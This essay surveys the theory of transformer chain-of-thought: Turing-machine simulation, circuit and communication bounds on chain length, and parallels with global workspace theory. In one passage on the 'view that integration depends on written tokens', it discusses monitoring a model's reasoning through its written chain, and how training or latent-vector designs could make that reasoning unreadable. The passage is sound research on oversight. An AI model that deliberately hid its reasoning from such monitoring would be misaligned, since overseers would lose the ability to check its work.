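In this solution, the last written token contains all the information needed from the part of the list already processed. One token is enough because the number of possible permutations does not grow with the length of the list. The contents of a Turing machine's tape do grow, so they can't fit into one token.

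### Rebuilding a tape from its history

To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each step, recording the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction the head moves. No token contains the full tape or the head's position, so the transformer has to use attention to reconstruct both from the changes recorded in earlier tokens.

Take a machine with one work tape whose head starts at cell 0. Leaving out the states, its first five tokens might be:

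| Token | Symbol written | Move | Cell it was written in | Head's cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | right | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | b | right | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | c | left | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | d | right | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | e | left | 2 | 1 |

The tokens record only the symbols and moves, so to write token 6, the model has to compute which symbol is under the head. If a move to the right counts as 1 and a move to the left as $-1$, the five moves add up to 1, so the head is at cell 1. The machine wrote there at steps 2 and 4, and the later symbol replaced the earlier one, so the cell contains d. A feed-forward network then applies the machine's rule for the current state and the symbol d to produce token 6. The model treats a cell the machine has never written to as blank, and it reads the input by looking up the prompt token at the input head's position.

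Attention computes averages rather than sums, which complicates the search. In a simplified version, the model averages the moves so far. The average was 1 before token 2, when there had been only one move, then 1/3 before token 4 and 1/5 before token 6. The head was at cell 1 all three times, but the model has a different number for that cell each time.

Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with what they call the layer-norm hash. Layer normalisation is a standard operation in transformers that shifts a vector so that its entries average zero and then scales it to a fixed length. They apply it to a vector of four numbers:

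$$\phi(x, y) = \frac{(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2y^2}}$$

If the head is at cell $h$ and the average divides by $i$, the average gives $h/i$. The model can also compute $1/i$ by averaging a value that is 1 at a single marked token and 0 elsewhere. The factor $1/i$ cancels in the vector $\phi(h/i, 1/i)$, leaving $\phi(h, 1)$, so all three visits to cell 1 give the same vector, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5).

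When the model uses these vectors as queries and keys, the score for cells $q$ and $k$ is

$$\phi(q,1) \cdot \phi(k,1) = \frac{qk + 1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

The score equals 1 only if $q = k$, since squaring both sides reduces the condition to $(q-k)^2 = 0$. For cells 1 and 2, the score is about 0.95. The highest score identifies the steps at which the head was at the same cell. To select the latest of these steps, the construction subtracts a tiny penalty that shrinks from each position to the next. The penalty is always smaller than the gap between an exact match and a near match, so it only breaks ties.

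The written token thus passes the latest state and change to the bottom of the network. Within a single forward pass, the model uses attention over the record to find the relevant older content and combines it with the state. A machine with 20 states and four symbols has only $20 \times 4 \times 3 = 240$ possible tokens, so each carries less than 8 bits, even when the tape holds millions of symbols. The simulation needs attention because one token cannot hold the tape, and it needs written tokens because a single pass cannot run through thousands of steps.

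### One token per gate

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes $T$ tokens can compute anything that a circuit with $T$ gates can. Each token is the output of one gate. For example, to compute "not $x_1$, and $x_2$" with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

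The position encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, specify the type of the next gate in the circuit and where its inputs come from. Attention fetches those inputs from the prompt or from earlier written tokens, and a feed-forward network computes the gate. The transformer writes the result as a token and feeds it back into the first layer, so the number of layers doesn't limit the circuit's depth.

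The result holds even if numbers have a constant number of bits, as long as the vectors' dimension grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length. However, every prompt length needs its own network with its own wiring plan, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine simulation uses the same weights for all lengths.

Li and his co-authors also showed that if the vectors can grow polynomially and precision logarithmically, writing $T$ tokens is exactly as powerful as a circuit with about $T+1$ gates, each of which may compute any function in TC0. Each pass can therefore combine many items at once, and the written tokens link the passes in series. In the original 2022 experiments on chain of thought, models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered directly. Li and his co-authors attribute this to the dots carrying no intermediate results back to the first layer.

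In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve particular problems that they probably can't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the example as a problem in modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Li and colleagues mention that Feng's group also covered a P-complete problem.

### Four tasks for small transformers

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks:

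| Task | What the written chain contains | Believed to need many serial steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 2 or 7 | The running sum | No |
| Combining permutations of five objects | The running product | Yes |
| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime below 1,000 | The result of each squaring | Yes |
| Evaluating a circuit | For each gate, its type, its inputs' values and its output | Yes |

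The models had vectors of length 512 and eight attention heads, and the number of layers varied. Training lasted up to a million steps, with 64 new examples per step. Some models learned to give only the answer, and others to write the chain first. A third group was trained to predict the same intermediate results at positions within the prompt, but could not read its predictions back. This "hint" condition tests whether the extra feedback a chain provides during training could alone explain an improvement.

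On permutations, models without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing one of five digits. On all three serial tasks, models that wrote a chain beat both other groups, with the widest margin among models with few layers. With a chain, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. Parallel computation can handle addition modulo 7, and as expected, shallow models in the hint condition did well on it at moderate lengths, although a chain still helped with long inputs.

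The comparison with the hint condition is good evidence that reading the results back makes the difference. It doesn't show that models would find such chains on their own, since the researchers designed every step and trained the models to reproduce it.

### From idealised attention to rounded softmax

Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bounds apply to transformers with or without special features, but their simulation needs three idealisations:

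- Attention must be saturated, which is another name for averaging over the positions tied for the highest score. Softmax always gives every position some weight.
- Causal masking must be strict, so that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself. Otherwise a search for the last visit to a cell could return the current position.
- The model must use projected pre-norm, which means that layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of the vector. Standard models normalise the whole vector, so the hash would depend on everything else stored there.

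The simulation also assumes log precision, now with a number of bits proportional to $\log(n + t(n))$. This is demanding in practice, because the score for cells 99 and 100 falls short of an exact match by only about 5 parts in a billion. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, even the score for cells 4 and 5 rounds to 1, the score for an exact match. Li and colleagues note that bfloat16 also has no number between 256 and 258, so a model that uses it cannot average exactly over 257 positions.

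Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, showed that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention and rounded numbers can simulate a Turing machine too. They write positions in binary, with one entry of the vector for each bit, and build a network in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1. The gap $\beta$ between the best attention score and the next best is then large enough for a moderate increase in the weights to make softmax behave almost like saturated attention. Over $n$ positions, the total difference in attention weights is at most

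$$2n\,e^{-\beta}$$

For a million positions, a gap of about 19 keeps the difference below 1%. After each attention layer, a small feed-forward network rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, so errors don't build up. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that rounding to bfloat16 is good enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

Their model also relies more on writing than Merrill and Sabharwal's. To locate the head, it regularly writes out the head's position in binary and adds the few moves made since, instead of averaging over the whole history. It finds the latest symbol in a cell by binary search, which takes one layer per bit of the position.

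As a result, the number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the running time. This reduces the difference between what a transformer can compute by writing intermediate tokens and what it can compute by answering at once. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a network of logarithmic depth can recognise any regular language up to a given length in a single pass, so it could combine permutations without writing anything. For harder problems, the difference probably remains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of finding the best plan when actions have uncertain outcomes. This takes polynomial time, but circuits of logarithmic depth cannot do it if widely believed conjectures hold.

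To test whether their assumptions predict what models learn, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on difficult Sudokus. Models with six layers did badly on puzzles that needed close to 16,000 written tokens, even though they had trained on puzzles of that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. These results fit better with a theory in which model size grows with the length of the text than with one in which numerical precision grows.

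They also studied a format in which the model regularly writes a summary and then continues from the summary alone. In theory, the text the model has to attend to then grows with the Turing machine's memory use rather than its running time. A 12-layer model trained on Sudokus needing at most 4,096 tokens solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which required between 1 and 9 million tokens each. Because each new segment started from the summary alone, the model could carry information forward only through written tokens. However, a conventional program had supplied both the search procedure and the summary format, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would develop such a notation by itself.

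## How many written steps a problem needs

A transformer can follow any list of cup swaps if it writes one token per swap, but a much shorter chain might also work. Each written token requires another forward pass, so theorists treat chain length as a resource, like running time or memory, and look for the minimum that a problem needs.

### Chains of logarithmic length

If a chain's length grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, a prompt of a million tokens gets a chain of about 20. Merrill and Sabharwal concluded from their bound on memory that a transformer with such a chain can only solve problems in L, and they knew of no concrete problem where such a short chain helps. Li and colleagues found a tighter limit, which is TC0 if precision is logarithmic and AC0 if it is constant. The same limits apply to a model that answers immediately.

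To illustrate their argument, suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes ten more, each of them 0 or 1. There are only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible chains, so a circuit can set up a separate branch for each. Each branch contains one complete chain, so it can check all ten tokens at once, testing whether the model would write each token after the ones before it. Exactly one branch passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer. With a chain of 1,024 tokens, the number of branches would have 309 digits.

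The two results rest on different assumptions about arithmetic. Li and his co-authors round after every addition, as real hardware does, which makes it harder to show that one forward pass stays in TC0. At logarithmic precision, they proved this only for numbers without an exponent and left the floating-point case open. They also allow a different network for each prompt length. But the branching argument requires only that a single pass stays in TC0. The transformers Merrill and Sabharwal studied meet this condition, so the lower ceiling applies to them as well.

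If TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain that combines $n$ permutations of five objects must grow faster than $\log n$. For a million permutations, this still leaves a wide gap between $\log_2 n$, which is about 20 tokens, and the million tokens known to be enough.

### A linear minimum for parity

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap for transformers with unique hard attention, where each head copies from a single position. It proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to $n$ to compute the parity of $n$ bits, the middle digit of the product of two $n$-digit binary numbers, or the median of $n$ numbers. The chain must grow at least in proportion to $|E| \log |V|$ to decide whether a path joins two points in a network of one-way roads without loops, where $|E|$ is the number of roads and $|V|$ the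 number of points. That is about as long as the list of roads. None of these bounds depends on a conjecture, and there are chains that match them up to logarithmic factors. For multiplication, the matching chain uses a Fourier transform and has about $n \log n$ tokens, compared with $n^2$ for the method taught at school.

A head that attends to only one position can still check whether *all* $n$ bits are 1 without a chain of thought, by attending to a 0 if there is one. This works because the position it attends to can depend on the whole prompt. The proof that a problem needs many steps has to account for this dependence, and can't rely only on each head attending to one position.

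Take a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer that has to find the parity of $n$ bits. The proof fixes more and more bits of the prompt until they determine everything the model writes:

1. Fix a share of the bits so that every vector the model computes over the prompt depends on at most $c$ of the remaining ones. Building on a 2020 result by Michael Hahn, one of the co-authors, the paper shows that this is always possible, with a $c$ that does not grow with $n$.
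2. The first written token depends only on the vectors at the last prompt position. Fixing at most $cL$ more bits determines it.
3. This token now enters the network as a known quantity. Go through the heads one at a time, from the bottom layer up. For each head, find the position that could get the highest score under any setting of the free bits, and fix the bits behind that position (at most $c$) to the values that produce this score. The head will then look there whatever the other bits are. Once every head has a fixed target, at a cost of at most $cHL$ bits, the next token is determined too.
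4. Do the same for each further token, including the answer.

If a fraction $\gamma$ of the bits was free after step 1, writing $T$ tokens uses up at most $cHLT$ of them. As long as one bit is still free, flipping it changes the parity but none of the tokens, so the model is wrong in one of the two cases. A model that is always right therefore needs

$$T \ge \frac{\gamma n}{cHL}$$

The $c$ in this proof is enormous. Each layer raises it from $c$ to at least $c(2^c + 1)$, so it grows from 1 to 3, then to 27, and to more than 3.6 billion after three layers. For a three-layer model, the inequality doesn't require any written steps until the list has billions of bits. The proof shows how the chain must eventually grow, but it gives no useful minimum for lists of the length people put in prompts.

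If a regular language is in AC0, a single pass is enough. Otherwise, the chain must grow linearly. The cup puzzle needs a linear chain because it includes parity, which is not in AC0, as a special case. If every swap involves either cups 1 and 2 or cups 3 and 4, a ball that starts at place 1 ends at place 2 exactly when the number of swaps of cups 1 and 2 is odd. With unique hard attention, writing the ball's place after every swap is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

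The number of steps needed also depends on what the model writes. If it writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots it needs for parity grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. Exponentially many dots are enough, because the model can then use each dot's position to compare the prompt with one of the $2^n$ possible lists.

Amiri and his co-authors also trained softmax transformers on lists of up to 500 bits, with some steps left out of the chain. The models still computed parity when the chain contained about every third running parity, but not when it contained much less. The theorem does not cover these models, because softmax attention with enough precision can compute parity without writing anything. Amiri and colleagues reply that training rarely finds weights that do this. Parity changes whenever any single bit changes, and earlier work by Hahn and Mark Rofin showed that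 transformers can represent such functions on long inputs only with weights that stop working if changed slightly. It is an open question whether another type of transformer could learn a much shorter chain for any of the four problems.

Proving that a particular problem needs a chain of thought much longer than linear in the input length seems out of reach. Since a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step, a problem that needs a quadratic chain must also take a Turing machine quadratic time. Theorists have not proved such time bounds even for NP-complete problems, which most of them believe take far longer.

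### Longer chains solve more problems

They can prove that such problems exist, however. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every reasonably well-behaved function $r(n) \ge n$,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

The symbol means the class on the right contains the one on the left and is strictly larger. For example, there is a problem that transformers can solve with a chain of $n^{1.01}$ tokens but not with any fixed multiple of $n$ tokens. The theorem applies to idealised transformers with log precision and saturated attention, and it doesn't depend on a conjecture.

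The corresponding theorem for Turing machines dates from 1965. Its proof uses diagonalisation to construct a machine that simulates each faster machine on some input and gives the opposite answer. This requires a universal machine, which can read the description of any other machine and run it. Le and his co-authors see no clean equivalent for transformers, whose programs consist of layers and weights rather than a list of rules.

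They start instead from the known simulations between transformers and Turing machines. A Turing machine can reproduce a chain of $t$ tokens in at most about $t^3$ steps (a generous estimate), and a transformer can reproduce $t$ steps with $t$ tokens. Applying both facts twice gives

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^3) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t^3) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^9) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t^9)$$

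By the 1965 theorem, $\mathsf{TIME}(t^3)$ and $\mathsf{TIME}(t^9)$ differ, so $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ and $\mathsf{CoT}(t^9)$ also differ. This result is too coarse to separate chains of length $n$ from chains of length $n^2$.

A technique called padding makes it finer. Suppose that chains of length $n$ could solve everything that chains of length $n^2$ can. Take a problem that transformers can solve with $n^3$ tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the chain has a million. If we add 1,000 asterisks to the prompt, it grows to 1,100 tokens, but the chain still has a million, which is less than $1{,}100^2$. By the assumption, some transformer can solve the padded problem with about 1,100 tokens, ignoring constant factors. A model given the original prompt can therefore write the asterisks itself and then continue as that transformer would, using about 2,100 tokens in total, well below $100^2 = 10{,}000$.

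So if $n$ tokens could replace $n^2$ tokens, they could also replace $n^3$. Repeating the argument twice raises the exponent to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the coarse result. Much of the paper's technical work is making the attention heads ignore the asterisks.

Padding lengthens the prompt, so the method fails for chains shorter than the prompt. Le and colleagues leave that case open. Their theorem also gives no example of a natural problem that needs the longer chain.

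### Limiting what passes between parts of the prompt

Chain length does not measure how much content has to travel from one part of a prompt to another. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed a model that does, the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut a prompt $x_1 \dots x_n$ after any token $x_k$. A BAPO has to find the answer using three functions:

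- The prefix oracle $f$ reads everything before the cut and passes on a summary of $a$ bits. It can't see what comes after the cut, just as the mask in a transformer hides later tokens.
- The attention function $g$ considers each token before the cut separately, in the light of everything after the cut, and decides whether to fetch it. At most $b$ tokens get through. If $g$ selects more, the BAPO must be able to work with any $b$ of them.
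- The suffix oracle $h$ receives the summary, the set $G$ of fetched tokens and everything after the cut, and gives the answer.

A BAPO solves a problem $p$ if, for every prompt and every cut,

$$h\big(f(x_1 \dots x_k),\; G,\; x_{k+1} \dots x_n,\; k\big) = p(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

The number $a$ is the prefix bandwidth and $b$ is the attention bandwidth. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough to solve it for prompts of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. The three functions can be arbitrarily complex, so this classification depends only on how much communication a problem requires.

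Following the cups is easy in this model. Wherever the cut falls, the prefix oracle can send the ball's current position in 3 bits, and the suffix oracle can continue from there.

Majority, the problem of deciding whether a list has more 1s than 0s, is hard. If we cut a list of 1,000 bits in half, the first half can contain any number of 1s from 0 to 500, and for any two of these counts, some second half gives them different answers. The summary of the first half therefore has to distinguish 501 cases, which takes 9 bits, and it gets longer as the list grows. Even a BAPO that can fetch $n^{0.99}$ of a list's $n$ bits needs a summary whose length grows in proportion to $\log n$.

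Circuit depth ranks these two problems the other way round, since majority is in TC0 and following the cups probably isn't.

A chain of thought removes the need for a growing summary. For majority, the model can write a running count of the 1s. Each new count depends only on the last count and the next bit, so very little information has to cross any cut. If the vocabulary is too small to give each count its own token, the model writes the count digit by digit. Schnabel and colleagues proved that with a long enough chain, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ are enough for any yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine can decide, up to any chosen prompt length.

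They also conjecture that trained language models behave as if their bandwidth were a small constant, although the cache could carry far more. Nobody knows what would cause such a limit. When they tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without a chain of thought, accuracy on BAPO-hard problems with 200 items was no better than guessing, while most models did well on BAPO-easy ones. But parity is also BAPO-easy, since a 1-bit summary is enough to solve it, and transformers are known to struggle to learn it, so bandwidth can't be the only obstacle.

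Of these models, BAPO comes closest to a formal theory of integration. Unlike circuit depth, bandwidth measures how much information from one part of a prompt must reach another before the two can be combined. The model also sets separate limits on a summary prepared in advance and on retrieval guided by what comes later. Because the summary must serve every possible continuation, it is, in a modest sense, available for different later uses. However, a BAPO produces only one answer to one fixed problem, and its definition does not distinguish a result that many operations can use from one that can only trigger a single response.

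### Token counts under limited bandwidth

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, worked out how long the chain must be if the bandwidth stays constant. For majority and triplet matching, the number of tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. Triplet matching is the task of deciding whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of some $m$. For finding a path in a network, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of connections. They prove these bounds by constructing two prompts with different answers for which the summary, the fetched tokens and the part after the cut are identical at every step. The BAPO therefore writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong.

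Known chains come close to these minimums, taking about $n \log n$ tokens for majority, $n$ for triplet matching and $n^2$ for a network of $n$ towns. These figures are for a stricter version of the model. In the original, a BAPO that copies out its prompt can then answer any yes-or-no question, including ones that no computer can solve, because one side of any cut contains a complete copy and the functions can compute anything. The stricter version closes this loophole by requiring that a BAPO with similarly limited bandwidth be able to produce the summary.

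Some hard problems need only a short chain of thought. In pointer chasing, each entry in a list points to another entry, and the model must follow these references for a given number of hops. The problem is BAPO-hard if the number of hops grows with the list, but one token per hop is enough. For example, following 20 references through a list of a million entries takes 20 tokens.

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on problems of size 5 to 101, with 500 examples of each problem at each size. With its hidden reasoning switched on, the model was nearly always right on majority, triplet matching and reachability, and the number of reasoning tokens it used rose roughly in proportion to problem size. The token count did not rise this way on easy problems, such as checking whether two strings are equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens for majority and triplet matching at size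 101, but got about a quarter of the longer majority lists wrong.

Linear growth in chain length fits the theory, but any model that works through a list item by item would show it, even if a shorter chain were possible. Capping the chain is a better test. With hidden reasoning off and a visible chain limited to 50 or 100 words, GPT-5.2 regained only part of the accuracy it had lost on triplet matching and reachability. With 200 words it was nearly perfect even at size 101, so its hidden chains were probably much longer than necessary. The test did not work for majority, because the model often did not count one item at a time.

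### What "necessary" means in these theorems

When these theorems make a chain of some length necessary, they mean that whatever the weights, a model that writes substantially fewer tokens will get at least one prompt wrong once prompts are long enough. The minimum depends heavily on the type of model:

| Problem | Log precision, averaging attention | Unique hard attention | BAPO with constant bandwidth |
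|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of $n$ bits | None | At least order $n$ | None |
| Following $n$ cup swaps | More than order $\log n$, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | At least order $n$ | None |
| Majority of $n$ bits | None | At least order $n$ | At least order $n$ |
| Finding a path in a network | More than order $\log n$, if TC0 ≠ NL | At least order $\lvert E\rvert \log \lvert V\rvert$ | At least order $\lvert E\rvert$ |

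(The minimum for majority with unique hard attention follows from the argument for parity. A chain much shorter than the list would leave most of the bits free, and those could still tip the majority either way.)

Of the four problems, only finding a path requires a chain in all three models, and for log precision this result depends on a conjecture. A proof that a task needs written tokens in one model therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another, or to a commercial system.

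The minimums are also for the worst case. If 900 of 1,000 bits are 1s, a random sample of thirty would almost always reveal the majority, but the proofs rely on lists where the numbers of 1s and 0s are much closer. The minimums also describe how the required steps increase as problems grow, so they don't show that combining two facts from a prompt requires a chain.

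## The view that integration depends on written tokens

A model can look up a year in one layer and a prize winner in the next, so it doesn't have to write anything to combine two facts. The case for written tokens has to rest on longer reasoning, where the dependent steps outnumber the layers. It runs as follows:

1. Long reasoning takes many operations, each of which needs the result of the one before.
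2. One forward pass can carry out only a fixed number of such operations in a row.
3. In a standard decoder, only the sampled token takes a result from the last layer back to the first.
4. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through written tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend an argument of this form, which they take from a 2025 paper by Korbak and others. They care about it because, if it is right, people could monitor a model's harder reasoning by reading its text. They make no claim about workspaces. The view that integration depends on written tokens goes further, from the claim that these tokens are necessary for long reasoning to the claim that they serve as a workspace.

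### How much of the argument survives

The way people solve a problem doesn't reliably show how many dependent steps it needs. Children often add by counting up one at a time and later recall the sum from memory, so adding 4 to 9 can take four steps or one. The argument depends on the shortest method available to a network of reasonable size. A fixed number of layers is enough to track four cups through any number of swaps, but it isn't enough for five cups if TC0 and NC1 differ. The argument also requires the number of steps to keep growing with the problem, since a large model has enough layers for ten swaps even if it takes them one at a time.

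The number of operations in a pass can be large even though it is fixed. The upper bounds for the Gemma 3 models are thousands of elementary operations per pass, but a single lookup takes many of these, so a chain of lookups is limited to dozens. Depth depends on a model's design as well as its size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, probably have less depth than ordinary models.

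The claim that only the token leads back to the first layer is a fact about wiring, and some designs are wired differently. In a network with recurrent layers, $L$ layers in all, vectors of length $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the longest path without a readable step grows roughly as

$$(L + T)\,\log D$$

If a model feeds its last vector back to its own input in place of a token, the number of sequential steps it can take without writing readable text grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a standard decoder, that number grows only with the logarithm of the length. A model with a permanent, unreadable memory has no limit, since any amount of earlier computation may have gone into the memory's contents. DiffusionGemma is an intermediate case because it passes both draft tokens and raw vectors from one round to the next. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, it usually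 stops after 12 to 16 of its 48 permitted rounds, so even if nothing passed between rounds counts as readable, its usual depth is about a third of the worst case.

If a problem's shortest chain of dependent operations is longer than a standard decoder can complete in one pass, the decoder has to send some of the work through written tokens to solve it. It may need only a few. If each step takes one layer, a 60-layer model can complete a chain of 600 steps with nine written tokens before the answer, while the other 590 results stay inside the network. A model may therefore need written tokens to finish a long chain and still do nearly all of its integration within individual passes.

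The argument also does not guarantee that the nine tokens mean what they seem to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable mainly because models first learn to imitate human text. Training a model to solve hard problems rewards the chain for being useful rather than for resembling human text, and they think much more of this training could make the text harder to read. Sheffield and colleagues, in contrast, define their measure so that tokens still count as natural language after any normal kind of further training, including reinforcement learning.

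### Chained operations in people

Workspace theorists have their own reason for connecting long reasoning with a workspace. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) asked people to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the result with 5. People could do either operation alone on a digit they had not consciously seen, but they could not do the two in sequence. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining depends on conscious control.

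Even then, people seemed to start comparing before they had finished adding, at first using the digit on the screen instead of the sum. For a 4, this early comparison points to "smaller than 5", although the correct answer is "larger". Chaining also slows people down. Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011), in *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, compared chained tasks with independent ones and found that chaining made reaction times longer and more variable, beyond the usual effect of doing two tasks one after the other.

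*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes a possible mechanism. Its basic unit is the production, a rule that links a condition to an action. Groups of neurons representing different productions gather evidence in parallel from the senses and from memory, and they inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. The brain can then broadcast the winning production's effects widely. These may include a movement, a shift of attention or a change in working memory. A change in working memory favours different productions in the next round, so working memory serves as the Turing machine's tape.

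One of their examples resembles the problem of finding who won a prize in the year a singer was born. A person sees a moving patch in the centre of a screen, with one patch above it and another below. If the central patch moves up, the person has to consult the upper patch, and if it moves down, the lower one. The person then looks in the direction that patch is moving. As in function composition, the first result determines where to find the information for the second.

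Decoding is similar in that a large parallel computation ends in the choice of one item, which is added to a record and influences the next parallel computation. But in Sackur and Dehaene's experiments, people needed conscious perception to chain just two operations, while one forward pass can chain dozens. If the ability to chain two operations were enough to count as a workspace, a transformer would already have one between its layers, and it would need written tokens only for much longer chains.

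A decoder also can't start its next pass until it has a token. In a brain, one step seems to run into the next, so Zylberberg and colleagues treat strict seriality as a first approximation. Their framework was largely conceptual, and the one detailed simulation they cite ran two *independent* tasks in sequence, so neither used the other's result. Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill later simulated chained tasks in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, using model neurons that communicate in brief pulses.

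### A network that learned to chain through a workspace

If a workspace is good for chaining, a network that has one should learn a procedure with many steps more easily. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, tested this on addition. Their network has to add a number from 1 to 9 to a digit from 0 to 9 and keep only the last digit of the sum. It has an input module, an incrementer that adds one, and an output module. The three communicate only through a workspace of ten numbers. To add 3 to 2, the network has to load the 2, call the incrementer three times to get 3, 4 and then 5, and send the 5 to the output.

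A small recurrent network, the router, decides at each time step how far to open a gate for each module. The content of the workspace is the gated sum of what the modules deliver:

$$gw_t = g_V\, e_V(V_t) + g_O\, O_t + g_D\, e_D(D_t)$$

Here $V$ is the input module, $O$ the incrementer and $D$ the output module. The $g$s are the gates, which sum to one, and the $e$s translate between a module's format and the workspace's. The incrementer works on the workspace's previous content, so each result is available for the next step.

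In the first version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed the modules by hand and trained only the router. The router learned the right sequence for every pair of numbers. In the second version, the network took images of handwritten digits as input and used learned modules. They trained the incrementer with the correct gate sequence supplied, then had the router learn the sequence without being given it. Accuracy was 90%, and the router often kept incrementing after giving its answer.

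They used the hand-designed version to test numbers left out of training. The workspace network had fewer parameters than a small Transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, but did significantly better than both in every test except adding 8 after training on 1 to 7. The larger the number it had to add, the longer its confidence took to build up, as one would expect of counting. The other two networks answered from the start, and their internal states hardly changed over the 20 time steps, which suggests that they had memorised sums.

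This clearly shows that a router can learn to chain operations through a small shared store. But the comparison between architectures is lopsided, because the workspace network started with a module that could already add one, while the other models had to learn arithmetic from examples. The Transformer also had 20 time steps, but the paper describes no way for it to read its own outputs back, so it had nothing comparable to a chain of thought. A Transformer trained to write each intermediate sum would have been a more informative comparison.

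Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen call their workspace an internal scratchpad and compare it to a language model's written one, but it holds a vector rather than words. They also cite work on feeding such vectors back into language models as evidence that text may not always be the best medium for intermediate steps. Their experiment therefore supports the importance of looping information through a small store much more than the importance of writing it down.

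There is a further complication. The router sees the number to be added but not the content of the workspace, so it must keep count of the increments in its own memory. The control of the sequence, which workspace theorists usually credit to the workspace, sits outside it in this network. (The authors suggest letting the workspace's content influence the gates in a later version.)

### The token loop and the four conditions

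In a decoder, either the newest token or the whole text so far could count as the workspace. Each satisfies some of the four conditions from Butlin, Long and others better than the other does:

| Condition | Newest token as workspace | Whole text as workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Partial | Partial |
| Limited capacity, with selection of what enters | Good on capacity, partial on selection | Partial on entry, absent on capacity |
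| Broadcast to all modules | Good | Good |
| Content of the workspace guides what enters next | Partial | Good |

Attention heads and feed-forward networks work in parallel within each layer, and some of them specialise. But they all read from and write to the same residual stream, so they are far less isolated than the processors of global workspace theory. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Butlin and his co-authors contrast transformers with a workspace. They say that transformers exchange information in pairs, which becomes computationally demanding as size increases, and that a workspace avoids this by making everything go through a narrow shared space.

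A single token is narrow, carrying less than 17 bits. The model also scores every token in its vocabulary and selects one, which resembles a competition. But the candidates are possible next words rather than contents from different modules, and the winner is often chosen partly at random. The token is also a bottleneck only for results that have to return to the first layer, because so much other information passes through the KV cache.

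The text as a whole has the opposite problem, which is that it can hold too much. The model adds its own results one token at a time, but the prompt enters all at once, and nothing has to leave within the length the model can handle. In the brain, new content pushes out old content. A chain of thought, by contrast, keeps a mistake from 500 tokens ago alongside its correction, as a notebook would.

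Broadcast is the property that the token loop matches best. A new token reaches every layer, including those that helped produce it. Nothing computed within a single pass can do this. *From cacophony to hierarchy* considers the J-space a partial answer to the objection that transformers lack a limited-capacity bottleneck. The J-space finding concerns one forward pass, so it does not by itself establish the recurrence that several theories of consciousness require, though written tokens could supply some of it.

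That a token can reach every layer doesn't mean that the network does anything with it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, devised a test for this difference. In their small language model, one module knows who holds each object, another knows where each person is, and the two communicate only through a learned workspace. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, where Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They then ask where the football is:

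- If the second module ignores the message, the answer is still "room".
- If the message already contained the finished answer and the module merely passes it on, the answer is "kitchen".
- If the module combines "Bill" with its own knowledge of where Bill is, the answer is "hospital".

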